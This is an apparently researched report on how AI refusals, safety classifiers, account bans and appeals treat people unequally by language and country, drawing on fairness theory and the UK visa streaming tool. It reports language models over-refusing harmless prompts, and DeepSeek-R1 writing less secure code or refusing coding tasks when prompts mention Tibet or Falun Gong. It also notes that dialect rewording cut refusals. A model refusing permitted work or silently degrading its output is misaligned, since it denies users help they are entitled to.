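English speakers sometimes face more refusals than speakers of other languages. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-5.2 refused 169 neutral prompts in English but none of them in Swahili, and more than 60% of those refusals concerned race or ethnicity. Gemini refused none in either language. GPT-5.2 probably reacted to particular English words, since the prompts had the same meaning in both languages.

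Martorell and colleagues translated all their requests into seven languages. Averaged over the models, refusal rates differed by at most five percentage points between languages, but individual models differed more. In the control set, the odds ratio between a model's most and least refused language was 1.65 times what chance would produce. The most refused language varied by model, so someone who writes in Hindi might get fewer refusals by switching models.

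*Analyzing Bias in False Refusal Behavior of Large Language Models* (2026) asked older models to rewrite hateful text politely and found many more wrong refusals in Spanish than in Chinese. But context can matter more than language. In *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B was given 200 harmless prompts that touched on violence, and it refused 15% of them in French and 13% in German. When the researchers added a prefix about a supreme court, the rates rose to 40% in French and 54% in German.

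Automatic counting can miss refusals in some languages and so hide unequal treatment. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a model that often refused harmless requests in Farsi and was more cautious about intellectual property in Farsi than in English. The AI judge missed Farsi refusals unless they came at the start of the reply, and Farsi replies often gave an explanation first. A study that relied on such a judge would overestimate how much help Farsi speakers got.

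Small samples are another weakness. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026) could use only 50 harmless prompts across all nine of its language combinations. Even if a model refused none of 50 prompts, its true refusal rate could be as high as 6%.

### False alarms from safety classifiers

Developers train classifiers mostly on English, and a classifier may learn to treat an unfamiliar script as a warning sign. A harmless question in Korean or Arabic then gets a higher risk score only because of its alphabet. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which describes an open classifier, calls this the script-to-label shortcut. HaloGuard's developers built its training data to remove the shortcut, and they report false positives and missed harm separately for non-English text.

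The multilingual test set PolyGuardPrompts has about 29,000 pairs of prompts and outputs in 17 languages, or roughly 1,700 per language. If half are harmless, a measured false positive rate of 2% in one language has a margin of error of about one percentage point. The set can therefore reveal a classifier that wrongly flags 10% of harmless Arabic text, but it is too small to reliably distinguish a 0.1% rate from a 0.2% rate.

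The correct labels are also open to dispute. HaloGuard's developers found that an English benchmark had labelled "Tell me a joke about men" as harmful. The benchmark counts flagging this request as correct, but the person who made it would call the flag a false positive. *BabelSafe* (2026) compares 11 multilingual classifiers on both false positive rate and the share of harm they catch. Developers need both numbers because a classifier can catch a large share of harm simply by flagging too much.

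Classifiers can also flag too little outside English. *To Lie or Not to Lie?* (2026) found that ShieldGemma, Google's open classifier, flagged 6% of prompts asking for misinformation in English, 4% in Arabic, 2% in Nepali and none in Igbo. Honest Igbo speakers are probably rarely flagged by mistake, but they also get little protection. Meta's lack of a Hebrew classifier similarly left more abuse in place.

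Haq and Saldías cite earlier research in which classifiers disproportionately flagged text resembling African American English, even when it didn't mention race. In their own experiment, refusals fell almost to zero when they rewrote the instruction to the model in that dialect or in Singlish, the colloquial English of Singapore. Someone who writes in dialect could therefore get more answers from the model but also more flags from the classifier that monitors her. The experiment used a single line of dialect written for the test, so it is weak evidence of how real speakers are treated.

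### Politically sensitive places and DeepSeek's code

Country can also affect the quality of an answer. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) reports a test of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that anyone can download. CrowdStrike gave the model 50 programming tasks and added irrelevant details about the customer to the system prompt, for example that the code was for a financial institution based in Tibet. Using 121 combinations of details and five attempts at each task produced 30,250 responses per model. An AI judge scored the code for security, and it agreed with a human about whether the code was vulnerable on 91% of 85 samples.

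DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 27.2% of the time when the prompt mentioned an industrial control system in Tibet, compared with 19% when the prompt gave no such details. Each combination of prompt details had only 250 responses, so a few gaps this large could arise by chance among 120 comparisons. The wider pattern is stronger evidence, since mentions of Tibet, the Uyghurs and the banned religious movement Falun Gong all made the code significantly less secure. The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after planning a full answer in its reasoning, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

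CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained the model to write bad code, and suggests instead that training to follow Chinese political rules may have given the model negative associations with these names, which then affected unrelated tasks. This is a hypothesis, as CrowdStrike did not examine the training in its test.

This differs from abuse scoring. The place described the organisation that would use the code, so a programmer in Ohio working for a Tibetan charity would get the worse code, while a Tibetan working for an American bank would not. The test involved no estimate of how likely a user was to be abusive, and no threshold separating users who got safe code from those who didn't. Blocked users know that something happened, but users who get insecure code may not find out until an attacker has found the flaw. CrowdStrike also ran the raw model, without the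 filters that DeepSeek may add to its own app, so the result doesn't measure that app.

### What providers' own systems have shown

| Outcome | Evidence on large providers' systems | Breakdown by user's country |
|---|---|---|
| The model refuses | Recent Claude, GPT and Gemini models, through developer access | An average over 24 models |
| A classifier flags | Mainly open classifiers, such as ShieldGemma | None in these studies |
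| The provider bans the account | User complaints and Anthropic's overall totals | None |

The evidence on refusals comes from models given a one-sentence system prompt and a line stating the user's country. The consumer versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini have much longer instructions, memory features and filters, so outside testers can't easily tell which part caused a refusal. Flagged requests also aren't always refused. For example, Anthropic's classifier for Fable 5 passes flagged programming requests to an older model, so the user still gets an answer.

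A provider that counts flags against an account can turn a small classifier gap into a large gap in bans. Suppose a service suspends anyone with three or more flags in a month, and an honest user sends 600 harmless prompts. If the expected number of false flags is *λ* and the errors are independent, her chance of suspension is

$$1 - e^{-\lambda}\left(1 + \lambda + \frac{\lambda^2}{2}\right)$$

With a false positive rate of 0.1%, *λ* is 0.6 and the chance of a wrongful suspension is about 2%. With a rate of 0.2%, *λ* is 1.2 and the chance is about 12%. Doubling the classifier's false positive rate in her language makes a wrongful suspension about five times as likely.

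This rule is invented, and real providers may ask staff to review cases before a ban. They also use evidence that no model or classifier processes, such as payment details and passports. If Anthropic did ban people for holding Russian passports, Claude could have answered all of them the same way it answers Americans.

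## Setting thresholds and replacing country with better signals

Small differences in error rates can turn into large differences in bans, so it matters how a service sets its threshold in each country. In the invented service, one behavioural flag catches 90% of abusers and wrongly flags 2% of legitimate users in both A and B. Its precision is 31% in A and 70% in B, because abuse is five times as common in B. A manager who compares only the precision figures may decide that the threshold in B is too high and lower it until precision is the same in both countries.

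### What equal precision costs country B

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, published an identity that gives the price of this decision. It follows from the definition of precision. Among flagged accounts, the number of legitimate users per abuser is (1 − precision)/precision. With *b* for the base rate, *r* for the share of abusers caught and *f* for the false positive rate, the same number is (1 − *b*)*f*/(*br*). Solving for *f* gives

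$$f = \frac{b}{1-b}\times\frac{1-\text{precision}}{\text{precision}}\times r$$

In A, the flag catches 2.2 legitimate users for every abuser. Suppose the lower threshold in B catches 97% of abusers there. To have the same 2.2 in B, the service must accept a false positive rate of

$$f_B = \frac{0.05}{0.95}\times 2.2\times 0.97 \approx 11.2\%$$

The 97% catch rate is a guess, but any catch rate from 90% to 100% gives a false positive rate between 10.4% and 11.6%.

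| Rule (invented figures) | Abusers caught | Legitimate users flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| B, same threshold as A | 4,500 (90%) | 1,900 (2%) | 70% |
| B, lowered to match A's precision | 4,850 (97%) | 10,670 (11.2%) | 31% |
| A, unchanged | 8,100 (90%) | 17,820 (2%) | 31% |
| A, raised to match B's precision | 6,570 (73%) | 2,770 (0.3%) | 70% |

Lowering the threshold in B catches 350 more abusers and flags 8,770 more legitimate users, or 25 for each additional abuser. Only 3.8% of the newly flagged users are abusive, so they are less likely to be abusive than the average user in B, where the base rate is 5%. Overall precision is still 31%, but only because it includes the obvious abusers whom the old threshold already caught.

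The manager could also match the two figures by raising the threshold in A. If the higher threshold still caught 73% of abusers in A, the change would spare about 15,000 legitimate users and let 1,530 more abusers through. But a legitimate user in B would then be more than six times as likely to be flagged as one in A.

### What the theorems rule out

Chouldechova was writing about COMPAS, a score that some US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. ProPublica had found that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk rating. The company behind the score replied that a high rating was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were true. In the Florida data, 51% of black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended. Chouldechova's identity shows that when base rates differ like this, a system with equal precision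 can't have both equal false positive rates and equal shares of missed cases.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores that state a probability. They considered three conditions:

- *Calibration*: a given score means the same probability in every group, so that 30% of the people who score 30% really are abusive, whichever country they are in.
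- Innocent people have the same average score in every group.
- Abusive people have the same average score in every group.

All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the system predicts perfectly. A system that comes close to meeting all three must be close to one of those cases. The theorem applies to human judges as well as software.

In the invented service, a calibrated score that combines the flag with the country would give flagged users 70% in B and 31% in A, and everyone else 0.5% in B and 0.1% in A. Legitimate users would then average 1.9% in B and 0.7% in A, although they behave equally well in both. If the service leaves country out, legitimate users have the same average score in both places, but every flagged user scores 39%, which is too low for B and too high for A.

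Neither theorem requires a service to use country. A single behavioural threshold gives A and B equal false positive rates and equal catch rates, and only precision differs. Chouldechova thinks that letting precision differ may be the best option in some cases, while Kleinberg and colleagues make no recommendation. The theorems also set no minimum error rate, so a better signal can reduce errors in both countries at once. A provider that flags 11% of innocent people in one country and 2% in another therefore can't claim that the theorems forced this gap, because it could have chosen equal error rates.

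### How a wrong base rate sustains itself

The calculations above assume that B's 5% and A's 1% are known. Chouldechova warns that her data recorded who was caught, not who reoffended. American police solved 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in the FBI figures she cites. If police catch one group more often than another, a fairness audit that uses their records will give misleading results.

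An online service that plans its searches from such records can keep repeating the error. Suppose the true abuse rate is 1% in both countries, and staff review 10,000 accounts a month, 4,000 in A and 6,000 in B. They find 40 abusers in A and 60 in B. If they divide the next month's reviews in proportion to these finds, B gets 6,000 again and the false difference persists. If they give B slightly more than its proportional share each month, the difference grows. Dividing finds by reviews would reveal the mistake, since 40 in 4,000 and 60 in 6,000 are both 1%.

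Ensign, Friedler and Neville (2017), in *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, proved that predictive policing software can keep sending police to the same neighbourhoods regardless of the true crime rate, and that changing the data it learns from can prevent this. Including crimes reported by the public weakened this feedback loop but did not remove it, so user reports probably wouldn't be enough to correct an abuse team's records either. In simulations with Baltimore crime data, *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing* (2026) found that bias grew in most scenarios but not all, depending on how the pattern of recorded crime changed.

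### The UK visa tool

The Home Office, the British ministry in charge of immigration, ran a system with such a loop from 2015 to 2020. Its "streaming tool" used a series of yes/no questions to rate each visa application green, amber or red. UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains that applicants whose nationality was on a "suspect" list automatically received a red rating. A high number of "adverse events" could put a nationality on the list, and these included visa refusals as well as overstaying and illegal work. Red applications were refused more often, so the rating helped produce the refusals that could keep a nationality on the list.

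The government's immigration inspector had published the refusal rates three years earlier. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) gives them for visit visas decided in Croydon in January and February 2017.

| Rating | Applications | Refused | Daily target per officer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 3.6% | 75 |
| Amber | 3,662 | 18.9% | 35 |
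| Red | 6,421 | 51.4% | 25 |

We can't tell from these figures how much of the difference the rating caused, since red applications may really have been weaker. In the extreme case, if the rating caused the whole difference, two equally honest nationalities, one rated red and one green, would build up refusal records that differed 14-fold. A refusal also doesn't prove that the applicant would have broken the rules, and the Home Office had no way to find out.

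Quality checks could make the loop worse. Bolt found that managers had to review decisions that went against the rating but not those that agreed with it, so an officer who approved a red application faced more scrutiny than one who refused it. When inspectors disputed decisions, managers appeared to defend them by citing the rating. The Home Office denied that the rating determined decisions, saying that officers had to assess every application whatever its colour.

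A migrants' charity and the legal campaign group Foxglove took the tool to court, and the government suspended it in August 2020 before a hearing. The government said in a letter that redesigning the tool did not mean it accepted the allegations (Trendall, 2020, *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*). No court ruled on the loop. The loop did not need machine learning, since the tool did not use AI, according to *Visas*, a minister's answer to Parliament (Malhotra, 2024).

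### Recognising shared addresses

Cloudflare found that carrier-grade NAT (CGNAT) addresses hit rate limits three times as often as others. An easy remedy may be to recognise those addresses and give them a higher limit. Website owners could do this without knowing anyone's country, and most of the benefit would go to people in places where CGNAT is common.

Higher limits for shared addresses also let abusers behind them send more requests. If a site allows an ordinary address 100 requests a minute and a shared one 5,000, a single program behind the shared address could send almost 5,000 a minute when few others are using it. A second limit for each browser or account would stop the simplest attempts, though a careful abuser can imitate many browsers.

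Abusers can also move to addresses that get lenient treatment, for example by buying a mobile SIM card. According to Giotsas and Fayed, the VPN and proxy addresses that Cloudflare's classifier mistook for CGNAT were mostly in blocks that also served home broadband customers, so an operator who wanted a higher limit would know where to rent addresses. The classifier also uses 24 hours of traffic, so it may miss an address that a provider has only just started sharing. Giotsas and Fayed don't report testing higher limits, so nobody outside Cloudflare can say how much abuse those limits would let in.

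### Judging behaviour instead of country

In the example, a service that drops its special threshold for B and applies the same behavioural threshold to everyone misses 350 more abusers but wrongly flags 8,770 fewer legitimate users. A second behavioural signal could make up for most of the missed abusers. Suppose that 60% of the abusers whom the flag misses share a payment method with a banned account, and that 0.5% of the remaining legitimate users do too, perhaps because they use a family card. In B, this signal would catch 300 more abusers and wrongly flag about 470 people. In A, it would catch 540 more and wrongly flag about 4,400. Even in A, it would wrongly flag about eight people per abuser caught, compared with 25 under B's lower threshold.

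The Home Office tried something similar when it withdrew its tool. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) lists the four questions that staff asked instead. They asked whether the applicant had recently travelled to Britain or Ireland, or lived in much of Europe; whether the trip would cost no more than 10% of a year's income; whether the applicant or a sponsor had been in work for two years; and whether the visit would last less than a month. If the answer was yes to three of the four, the application went to a junior officer as "non-complex".

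These questions don't mention nationality, but the answers still correlate with it. A £1,500 trip passes the income test only if the applicant earns £15,000 a year, which is common in Canada and rare in Malawi. Behavioural signals in AI services can also depend on country. A model that treats activity at 3 a.m. California time as suspicious will mostly flag people in Asia.

The experiment didn't last long enough to show how much abuse it let through. It began during the pandemic, when few people were applying, and in October 2021 the Home Office brought back a list of nationalities for closer examination. Neal doesn't compare abuse rates before and after.

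Abusers will imitate ordinary customers once they know that behaviour counts. But a distiller who keeps each account down to a normal workload needs more accounts, more cards and more time, whereas hiding their country takes a foreign phone number and a VPN, a small one-time expense. Adaptation is more serious when a single request can do the damage, as with working attack code, because slowing the abuser down achieves little. In those cases, the provider has to judge the request itself.

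### Country as a trigger for a check only

A service that wants to keep using country can use it to decide whom to ask for more proof. Suppose it keeps B's old threshold for bans and sends only the 9,120 people between the old and new thresholds to a step-up check. If 5% of the honest ones fail or give up, about 440 lose access instead of 8,770. If 60% of the 350 abusers fail, the check stops 210 and lets 140 through.

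The current British visa system works roughly this way. Nationality, combined with other facts, can send an application to a more senior officer or to extra checks, but the officer is supposed to decide it on its merits. Neal reports that the checks uncovered 80 to 100 forged documents in Croydon in one week, notably more than before. Without the total number of documents checked, the precision is unknown.

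Risk profiling makes honest applicants wait longer. Of the visit applications received on 1 November 2022, the Home Office decided 92% of the non-complex ones within 15 working days, but only 50% of the complex ones. One profile put everyone of a particular nationality who applied at a certain centre for a six-month visa on the slower route, because about 6% of matching applicants had claimed asylum after getting a visa. Claiming asylum is legal, so the 6% is not a rate of wrongdoing.

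The extra check also may not happen. Tuckett (2026), in *An inspection of overstayers*, found that the system routed 29,402 student applications as complex in just over a year, and that 43% of them had no additional check or interview. Officers granted 69% of the 29,402. Some officers handling work visas told inspectors that they skipped checks to meet their daily targets. When the Home Office asked outside bodies to confirm documents for visit visas, it got no reply 36,263 times in 18 months, and an applicant cannot control whether her bank answers.

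A service that copies this approach needs enough staff for the checks, or "more scrutiny" will just mean a longer wait. It also has to keep a failed check from counting against the user in future scores, or the feedback loop will return. Determined abusers will borrow or buy identities, though needing one for every account makes mass sign-ups more expensive. The identity checks also make more errors for some groups than for others, and in US credit, such extra demands can be discrimination.

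### Limiting the weight of country

A service could also keep country in the score but cap its influence. In the example, being in B multiplies the odds of abuse by about 5.2. If the service let country at most double the odds, a flagged user in B would score 48%, although the true probability is 70%. The service would deliberately give up calibration to limit how much anyone's country counts. It would also miss some abusers in B whom the uncapped score would have caught, and how many depends on the number of accounts whose scores the cap moves below the threshold.

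The cap matters less for users with a history of normal use. If a year of normal use cuts the odds of abuse by a factor of 20, a user in B with that history has a risk of about 0.26%, well below the 1% of an average newcomer in A. Removing country from the score after a few months of normal use would have much the same effect, and it would have helped the Brazilian customers whose long histories did not cancel the penalty for their addresses. Abusers can respond by letting accounts age before using them, but this delays them, and resellers who need thousands of accounts would have to plan months ahead.

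A cap on the country field alone won't work if the phone prefix, the card and the time zone each add their own penalty. The service has to cap their combined effect, which it can test by changing all the country-related fields on a real account together and comparing the scores before and after. If the account still scores higher with country B's details, a higher threshold for B can cancel the difference. Chouldechova mentions separate cut-offs as one way to equalise errors between groups. Unequal thresholds can therefore protect people in a suspect country as well as burden them, but the service has to keep recording country to set those thresholds.

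### Random review and audits by country

To choose sensibly between these remedies, a service needs an unbiased measure of abuse. The best way to get one is to review a random sample of accounts from each country, whatever their scores. If staff check 2,000 accounts in each, they should find about 20 abusers in A and 100 in B. Allowing for chance, that puts A's base rate between roughly 0.6% and 1.4% and B's between 4% and 6%, enough to show that the difference is real. Reviewers should not see the country, or they may look harder at accounts from B.

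Unlike this sample, a second one lets additional abuse through, because it leaves some flagged accounts open to measure wrongful blocks. If the invented service released a random 1% of its 32,320 flagged accounts and watched them, about 126 abusers would remain active for a while, and about 197 honest people would keep their access. About 64 of the released accounts would be in B, enough to estimate the flag's precision there to within about 11 percentage points. For dangerous uses, the provider can switch off the riskiest functions on the released accounts.

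The British visa inspections show why it matters which group is sampled. Neal's inspectors drew 100 visit applications at random and judged that the system had routed 96 correctly. Tuckett's inspection covered 100 people who had received visas and later overstayed. That sample is useful for finding missed warnings, but it contains no honest visitors. According to Tuckett's report, the Home Office can't reliably estimate how many overstayers there are. The department rightly left overstaying out of its risk profiles for that reason, but the profiles are still based partly on past refusals for deception.

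Using random samples, a service can compute false positive rates by country and compare them as ratios, as Kamalaruban and colleagues did for men and women. A service that scores country already has the data it needs. The main difficulty is small countries. If the underlying false positive rate is 2%, the system will wrongly flag about 20 of 1,000 legitimate accounts, give or take nine, so an audit couldn't distinguish that rate from 2.5%. The service can pool data from several years or countries to get a larger sample. It should also audit people whose signals disagree, such as a local address with a foreign phone number, because an average for Portugal would hide what happens to Russians who live there.

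Someone also has to act on audits. Neal found that 13 of the Home Office's 45 nationality profiles were past their review dates and another 13 had no review date. How much abuse gets through after an audit depends on the correction. Raising B's threshold from the lowered level back to A's would let through the 350 abusers already counted.

Publishing a false positive rate for Kenya would give a reseller very little help in avoiding the flag, though companies often object that such figures would help abusers. Publishing the rules might help them. Random selection is also hard to evade, because an abuser can't lower his chance of being selected by changing his behavior. He can still look innocent to the reviewer, and if he does so with a rented phone number from B, the sample will count him as an honest user in B and the measured base rate there will be slightly too low. Successful appeals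 can add more examples of wrongly flagged accounts.

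## Notice and appeal

A random sample can show a service how many people in each country it wrongly flags, but it doesn't restore their accounts. To get an account back, a user has to learn the reason for the decision and persuade someone at the company that it is wrong. In the forum post about a suspension in June 2026, Amir6 never learned the specific reason. Anthropic's emails mentioned the supported-country policy but gave no date or specific signal. Amir6's best guess was that the suspension came from spending a couple of hours trying Claude Fable 5, which the US government had since barred to foreigners. If the real cause was a VPN, an appeal about Fable would not have addressed it.

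### What the user needs to know and send

"Unsupported location" is too vague a reason, because different location errors call for different evidence.

| What went wrong (invented cases) | What the user needs to hear | What would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| A travel eSIM gave her phone a Chinese address | The inferred country and the dates | The eSIM receipt |
| She moved from Russia to Portugal but kept her old number and card | Her phone and card suggest Russia | A Portuguese residence permit, lease or payslip |
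| She lives in Georgia without a permit, and the company took her Russian passport as proof of residence | The passport counted against her | A lease or utility bill |
| She opened the account in Moscow before emigrating | The sign-up location counted against her | Proof of her new residence, if the rule lets a later move count |
| Her employer has a Chinese majority owner | The company's ownership is the problem | Ownership records, which she may not have |

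In the Moscow case, documents will help only if the reviewer is allowed to accept that the user has moved. In the Georgian case, the company has to accept weaker evidence than the photo ID GitHub required. Leases and utility bills are easier to forge, so a company that accepts them will reinstate some people who lied.

A service can tell a user which country it inferred and what type of signal it used. Companies often object that giving reasons helps abusers, but a reseller in Shenzhen learns nothing from hearing that the company thinks he is in China. The objection is fair for the exact test, which the service can keep private, since a reseller who learns that the service checked his clock will change it.

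In preliminary findings of October 2025, the European Commission said that Facebook and Instagram did not appear to let users explain themselves or attach documents when they appealed. Fines for such failures can reach 6% of global revenue, according to the law firm RPC's *Commission presses platforms on appeals notice and action and transparency under DSA* (2026).

A user's evidence is useful only if the reviewer can overrule the score. Meta's software rejected the Al-Shifa appeal without human review, and the Home Office's quality checks discouraged visa officers from overruling the score. A reviewer who reads the user's documents before seeing the score is probably less likely to defer to it.

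Human review of appeals is a small expense for a company of Anthropic's size. Anthropic received 398,000 appeals in the first half of 2026. At ten minutes each, reviewing them all would take about 66,000 hours, or roughly 80 full-time reviewers.

Delay also harms people who eventually win. Anthropic says appeals currently take longer than normal, and its help page gives no deadline. Amir6 reported an estimate of about ten business days. A deadline is more effective if the company must restore the account when it misses the deadline, perhaps without the riskiest functions. Resellers could exploit this by filing thousands of appeals at once, so the company might limit automatic restoration to people who have paid for several months.

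The user also needs her past work while she waits. Anthropic may restrict what banned users can export, depending on the violation. Amir6's export was a file of about 235 bytes with a name, phone number and time zone but no conversations. A restriction may make sense for someone who was building malware, but it is hard to justify when the only dispute is where the user lives.

### Anthropic's appeal figures

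Anthropic publishes how many accounts it bans, how many people appeal and how many win. The first figures cover the second half of 2024 (Anthropic, 2025), and the newest run to June 2026 (Anthropic, 2026).

| Half-year | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals overturned | Share of bans overturned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4% | 0.14% |
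| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 3% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 11% | 0.37% |

It is tempting to read the last column as the share of bans that were wrong, but it is closer to a minimum. Let *V* be the number of overturned bans, *a* the share of wrongly banned people who appeal, and *s* the share of their appeals that succeed. If no abuser wins an appeal, the number of wrongful bans is

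$$W = \frac{V}{a \times s}$$

Anthropic's totals for early 2026 are consistent with very different numbers of wrongful bans. If everyone wrongly banned appealed and won, there were 42,000 wrongful bans, or 0.4% of all bans. If a fifth appealed and half of them won, there were 420,000, or about 4%. If only 5% appealed and 30% of them won, there were 2.8 million, or about a quarter.

A low overturn rate on appeals can mean that a company makes few mistakes, that its reviewers rarely admit them, or that abusers file most of the appeals. A high rate might reflect careless bans or generous reviewers. GitHub's 85% overturn rate in 2020 mostly reflected who chose to appeal.

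The share of bans that were overturned is also hard to interpret, because one reseller can own thousands of the banned accounts. If 10 million of the 11.4 million banned accounts were bulk accounts, the 42,000 overturned bans would make up 3% of the remaining 1.4 million. Anthropic also probably compiled its figures before answering some of the June appeals, which would lower the rate.

Between the last two half-years, bans and appeals each rose about eightfold, and overturned bans rose 25-fold. Anthropic hasn't explained why. It may have made more mistakes, or reviewed appeals more carefully. It may also have issued more bans that are easy to correct, such as bans on adults wrongly thought to be under 18, who can prove their age with an identity document.

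None of the figures is broken down by country or reason. For the first half of 2025, Anthropic (2025) linked bans only to its Usage Policy. For the second half, Anthropic (2026) also listed the terms of service and the Supported Region Policy as grounds. The first two rows may therefore omit country-based bans, or Anthropic may just have described the same kind of count more fully in the later report.

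Overall totals can hide a very unfair result for a small group. Suppose that 2,000 of the 398,000 appeals came from emigrants whom Anthropic had wrongly identified as being in Russia, and that it rejected every one. Leaving those appeals out would raise the overturn rate by less than a tenth of a percentage point. All of these figures predate the complaints from Russian passport holders that Meduza and Tech Times UK reported in October 2026.

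### Figures from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI gives no comparable worldwide totals. Its *Trust & transparency* counts child-safety reports and government requests for data, but not bans or appeals. OpenAI also publishes content moderation spreadsheets covering users in the EU, which its *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains. The spreadsheets count warnings under suspended service, so adding up the suspensions would include people who never lost access.

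OpenAI's descriptions of its appeals process also differ. In its report for 2024, OpenAI wrote that it generally lets people appeal when it closes their accounts, and that a human agent reviews these appeals. *Transparency and content moderation* says only that OpenAI "may" tell users its reasons and "may" reassess a decision in light of new information. In the forum thread *Account Deactivated*, a user who had lost years of work reported an automated rejection. OpenAI's support staff suggested appealing again but could not give a timeline. A person may still have reviewed the case, but the user had no way to tell.

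Google's published figures cover its largest services, such as Search and YouTube, but not Gemini. They appear in reports it must publish every six months, such as the *EU Digital Services Act (EU DSA) Biannual VLOSE/VLOP Transparency Report* (2025). *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, an analysis of such reports on a personal website, calculated that YouTube reversed its decision in 9.6% of the complaints it resolved in the second half of 2025. Google disclosed no outcomes for the 17.8 million complaints that Search received.

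Other companies reversed a far larger share, including TikTok with 46% and the online shop SHEIN with 94%. SHEIN is probably not ten times as careless as YouTube, since the two receive different kinds of complaints. YouTube's low rate may partly reflect the number of unfounded complaints it receives. It suspended people about 1.5 million times for filing manifestly unfounded ones. The rates also depend on how appeals are counted. Tumblr approved 42% of its EU users' appeals in the same months, according to Automattic's *Appeals by Reporters*, but the figure becomes 47% if duplicates are left out.

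### Rights under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) gives people in the EU a right to reasons and appeals. How much of it applies depends on the kind of service, and the text published by the Council of the EU sets out several levels.

| Kind of service | Main duties that matter here |
|---|---|
| Any intermediary, such as a network or host | Explain in its terms how it moderates what users provide, and report once a year on complaints and reversals |
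| Hosting service, which stores users' information | Give a clear and specific reason when it removes something or closes an account because of what the user provided |
| Online platform, which also spreads that information to the public | Accept free complaints for at least six months, not leave the decision to software alone, and cooperate with outside dispute bodies |
| Very large platform or search engine, with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Assess risks to fundamental rights and reduce them |

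The company must tell the user which facts it relied on, which rule it applied, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. The explanation must be precise enough for the user to mount that challenge. A letter that mentions only "signals" would probably not meet these requirements, if they apply.

The duty to give reasons may not apply to a country-based ban, because it covers decisions made because "the information provided by the recipient" is illegal or breaks the company's terms. That clearly includes a hateful post. A lawyer could argue that it also includes an uploaded passport or a false country given at sign-up, but an internet address that a lookup table places in Belarus seems far from what the law was meant to cover. The right to complain has the same limit.

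It is also unclear how far AI chatbots count as online platforms. A private conversation doesn't reach the public, so it doesn't by itself make the service an online platform, but shared conversations and a public catalogue of custom chatbots might. OpenAI accepts that users may challenge "certain" decisions under the complaint rule. According to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the law. Anthropic also calculated that its number of EU users was well below the 45 million threshold in the six months to October 2025.

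On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, which brings extra duties from January 2027 (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*). ChatGPT's search function had about 185.6 million monthly users in the EU in the six months to September, according to OpenAI's *EU Digital Services Act (DSA)*. But the rules on complaints and outside dispute bodies apply to online platforms, so designation as a search engine doesn't by itself give a banned ChatGPT user an outside appeal. It remains open whether the Commission will ever designate the chat function, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

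Vermeulen and Lemoine point out that the designation will also let approved researchers request data from OpenAI to study systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights. A researcher could ask for data on account closures and successful appeals by country, though OpenAI might answer that account checks have nothing to do with search.

Users can also complain to a national regulator about any intermediary service, according to *User rights* by the Polish regulator UKE. In Germany, complaints to the regulator rose from 884 in 2024, when the reporting period was shorter, to 3,321 in 2025. heise online's *DSA Report* found that people objected mainly to poor reasons for account suspensions and to opaque removals. Only people in the EU have these rights, so the Russian engineer in Portugal has them but the Russian subscriber in New Zealand does not.

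### What outside dispute bodies have decided

By February 2026, platforms had reversed 30% of the 165 million decisions that EU users had challenged directly with them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). Outside dispute bodies overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed in the first half of 2025. But *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* found only about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints in the second half of 2025.

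The same analysis found that 85.5% of decisions by outside bodies went against the platform, and suggested that stronger cases reach this stage or that platforms judge themselves too leniently. Figures from Appeals Centre Europe, one of the largest of these bodies, suggest a more mundane explanation. Its *Transparency Report* (2026) covers disputes about six social media platforms from April 2025 to March 2026.

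| Outcome | Decisions |
|---|---|
| Reviewed the content and agreed with the platform | 1,193 |
| Reviewed the content and overturned the decision | 1,714 |
| Found for the user because the platform sent no content | 7,378 |

Users won 88% of these cases, but in most of them the Centre's staff had not seen the evidence. When staff reviewed the content, they overturned 59% of decisions. Other bodies may work differently, but default decisions like these probably account for much of the 85.5%.

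The problem is clearest with account suspensions. The Centre received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about them but could review fewer than 150, and it overturned the suspension in 35% of those. For each suspension, it asks the platform for the last piece of content that broke the rules. Platforms often said they couldn't find it, or sent only the text of the user's profile. A ban based on a phone prefix and a time zone involves no offending post, so an outside reviewer would need to see the signals instead, which companies guard more closely.

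A win may also change little, because the Centre's decisions aren't binding. The Centre doesn't get consistent information on whether platforms carry them out. It took 65 days on average, which is a long time for someone who needs the account for work. Still, the process is free for the user, and TikTok restored a Romanian user's account after the Centre found that his post was not hate speech.

### Decisions made by software alone

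The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) may suit country-based bans better, because it covers personal data whether or not a service publishes anything. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision made solely by software if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Exceptions include decisions necessary for a contract and decisions to which the person has explicitly agreed. In those two cases, the company must still let the person reach a human, give their side and contest the decision.

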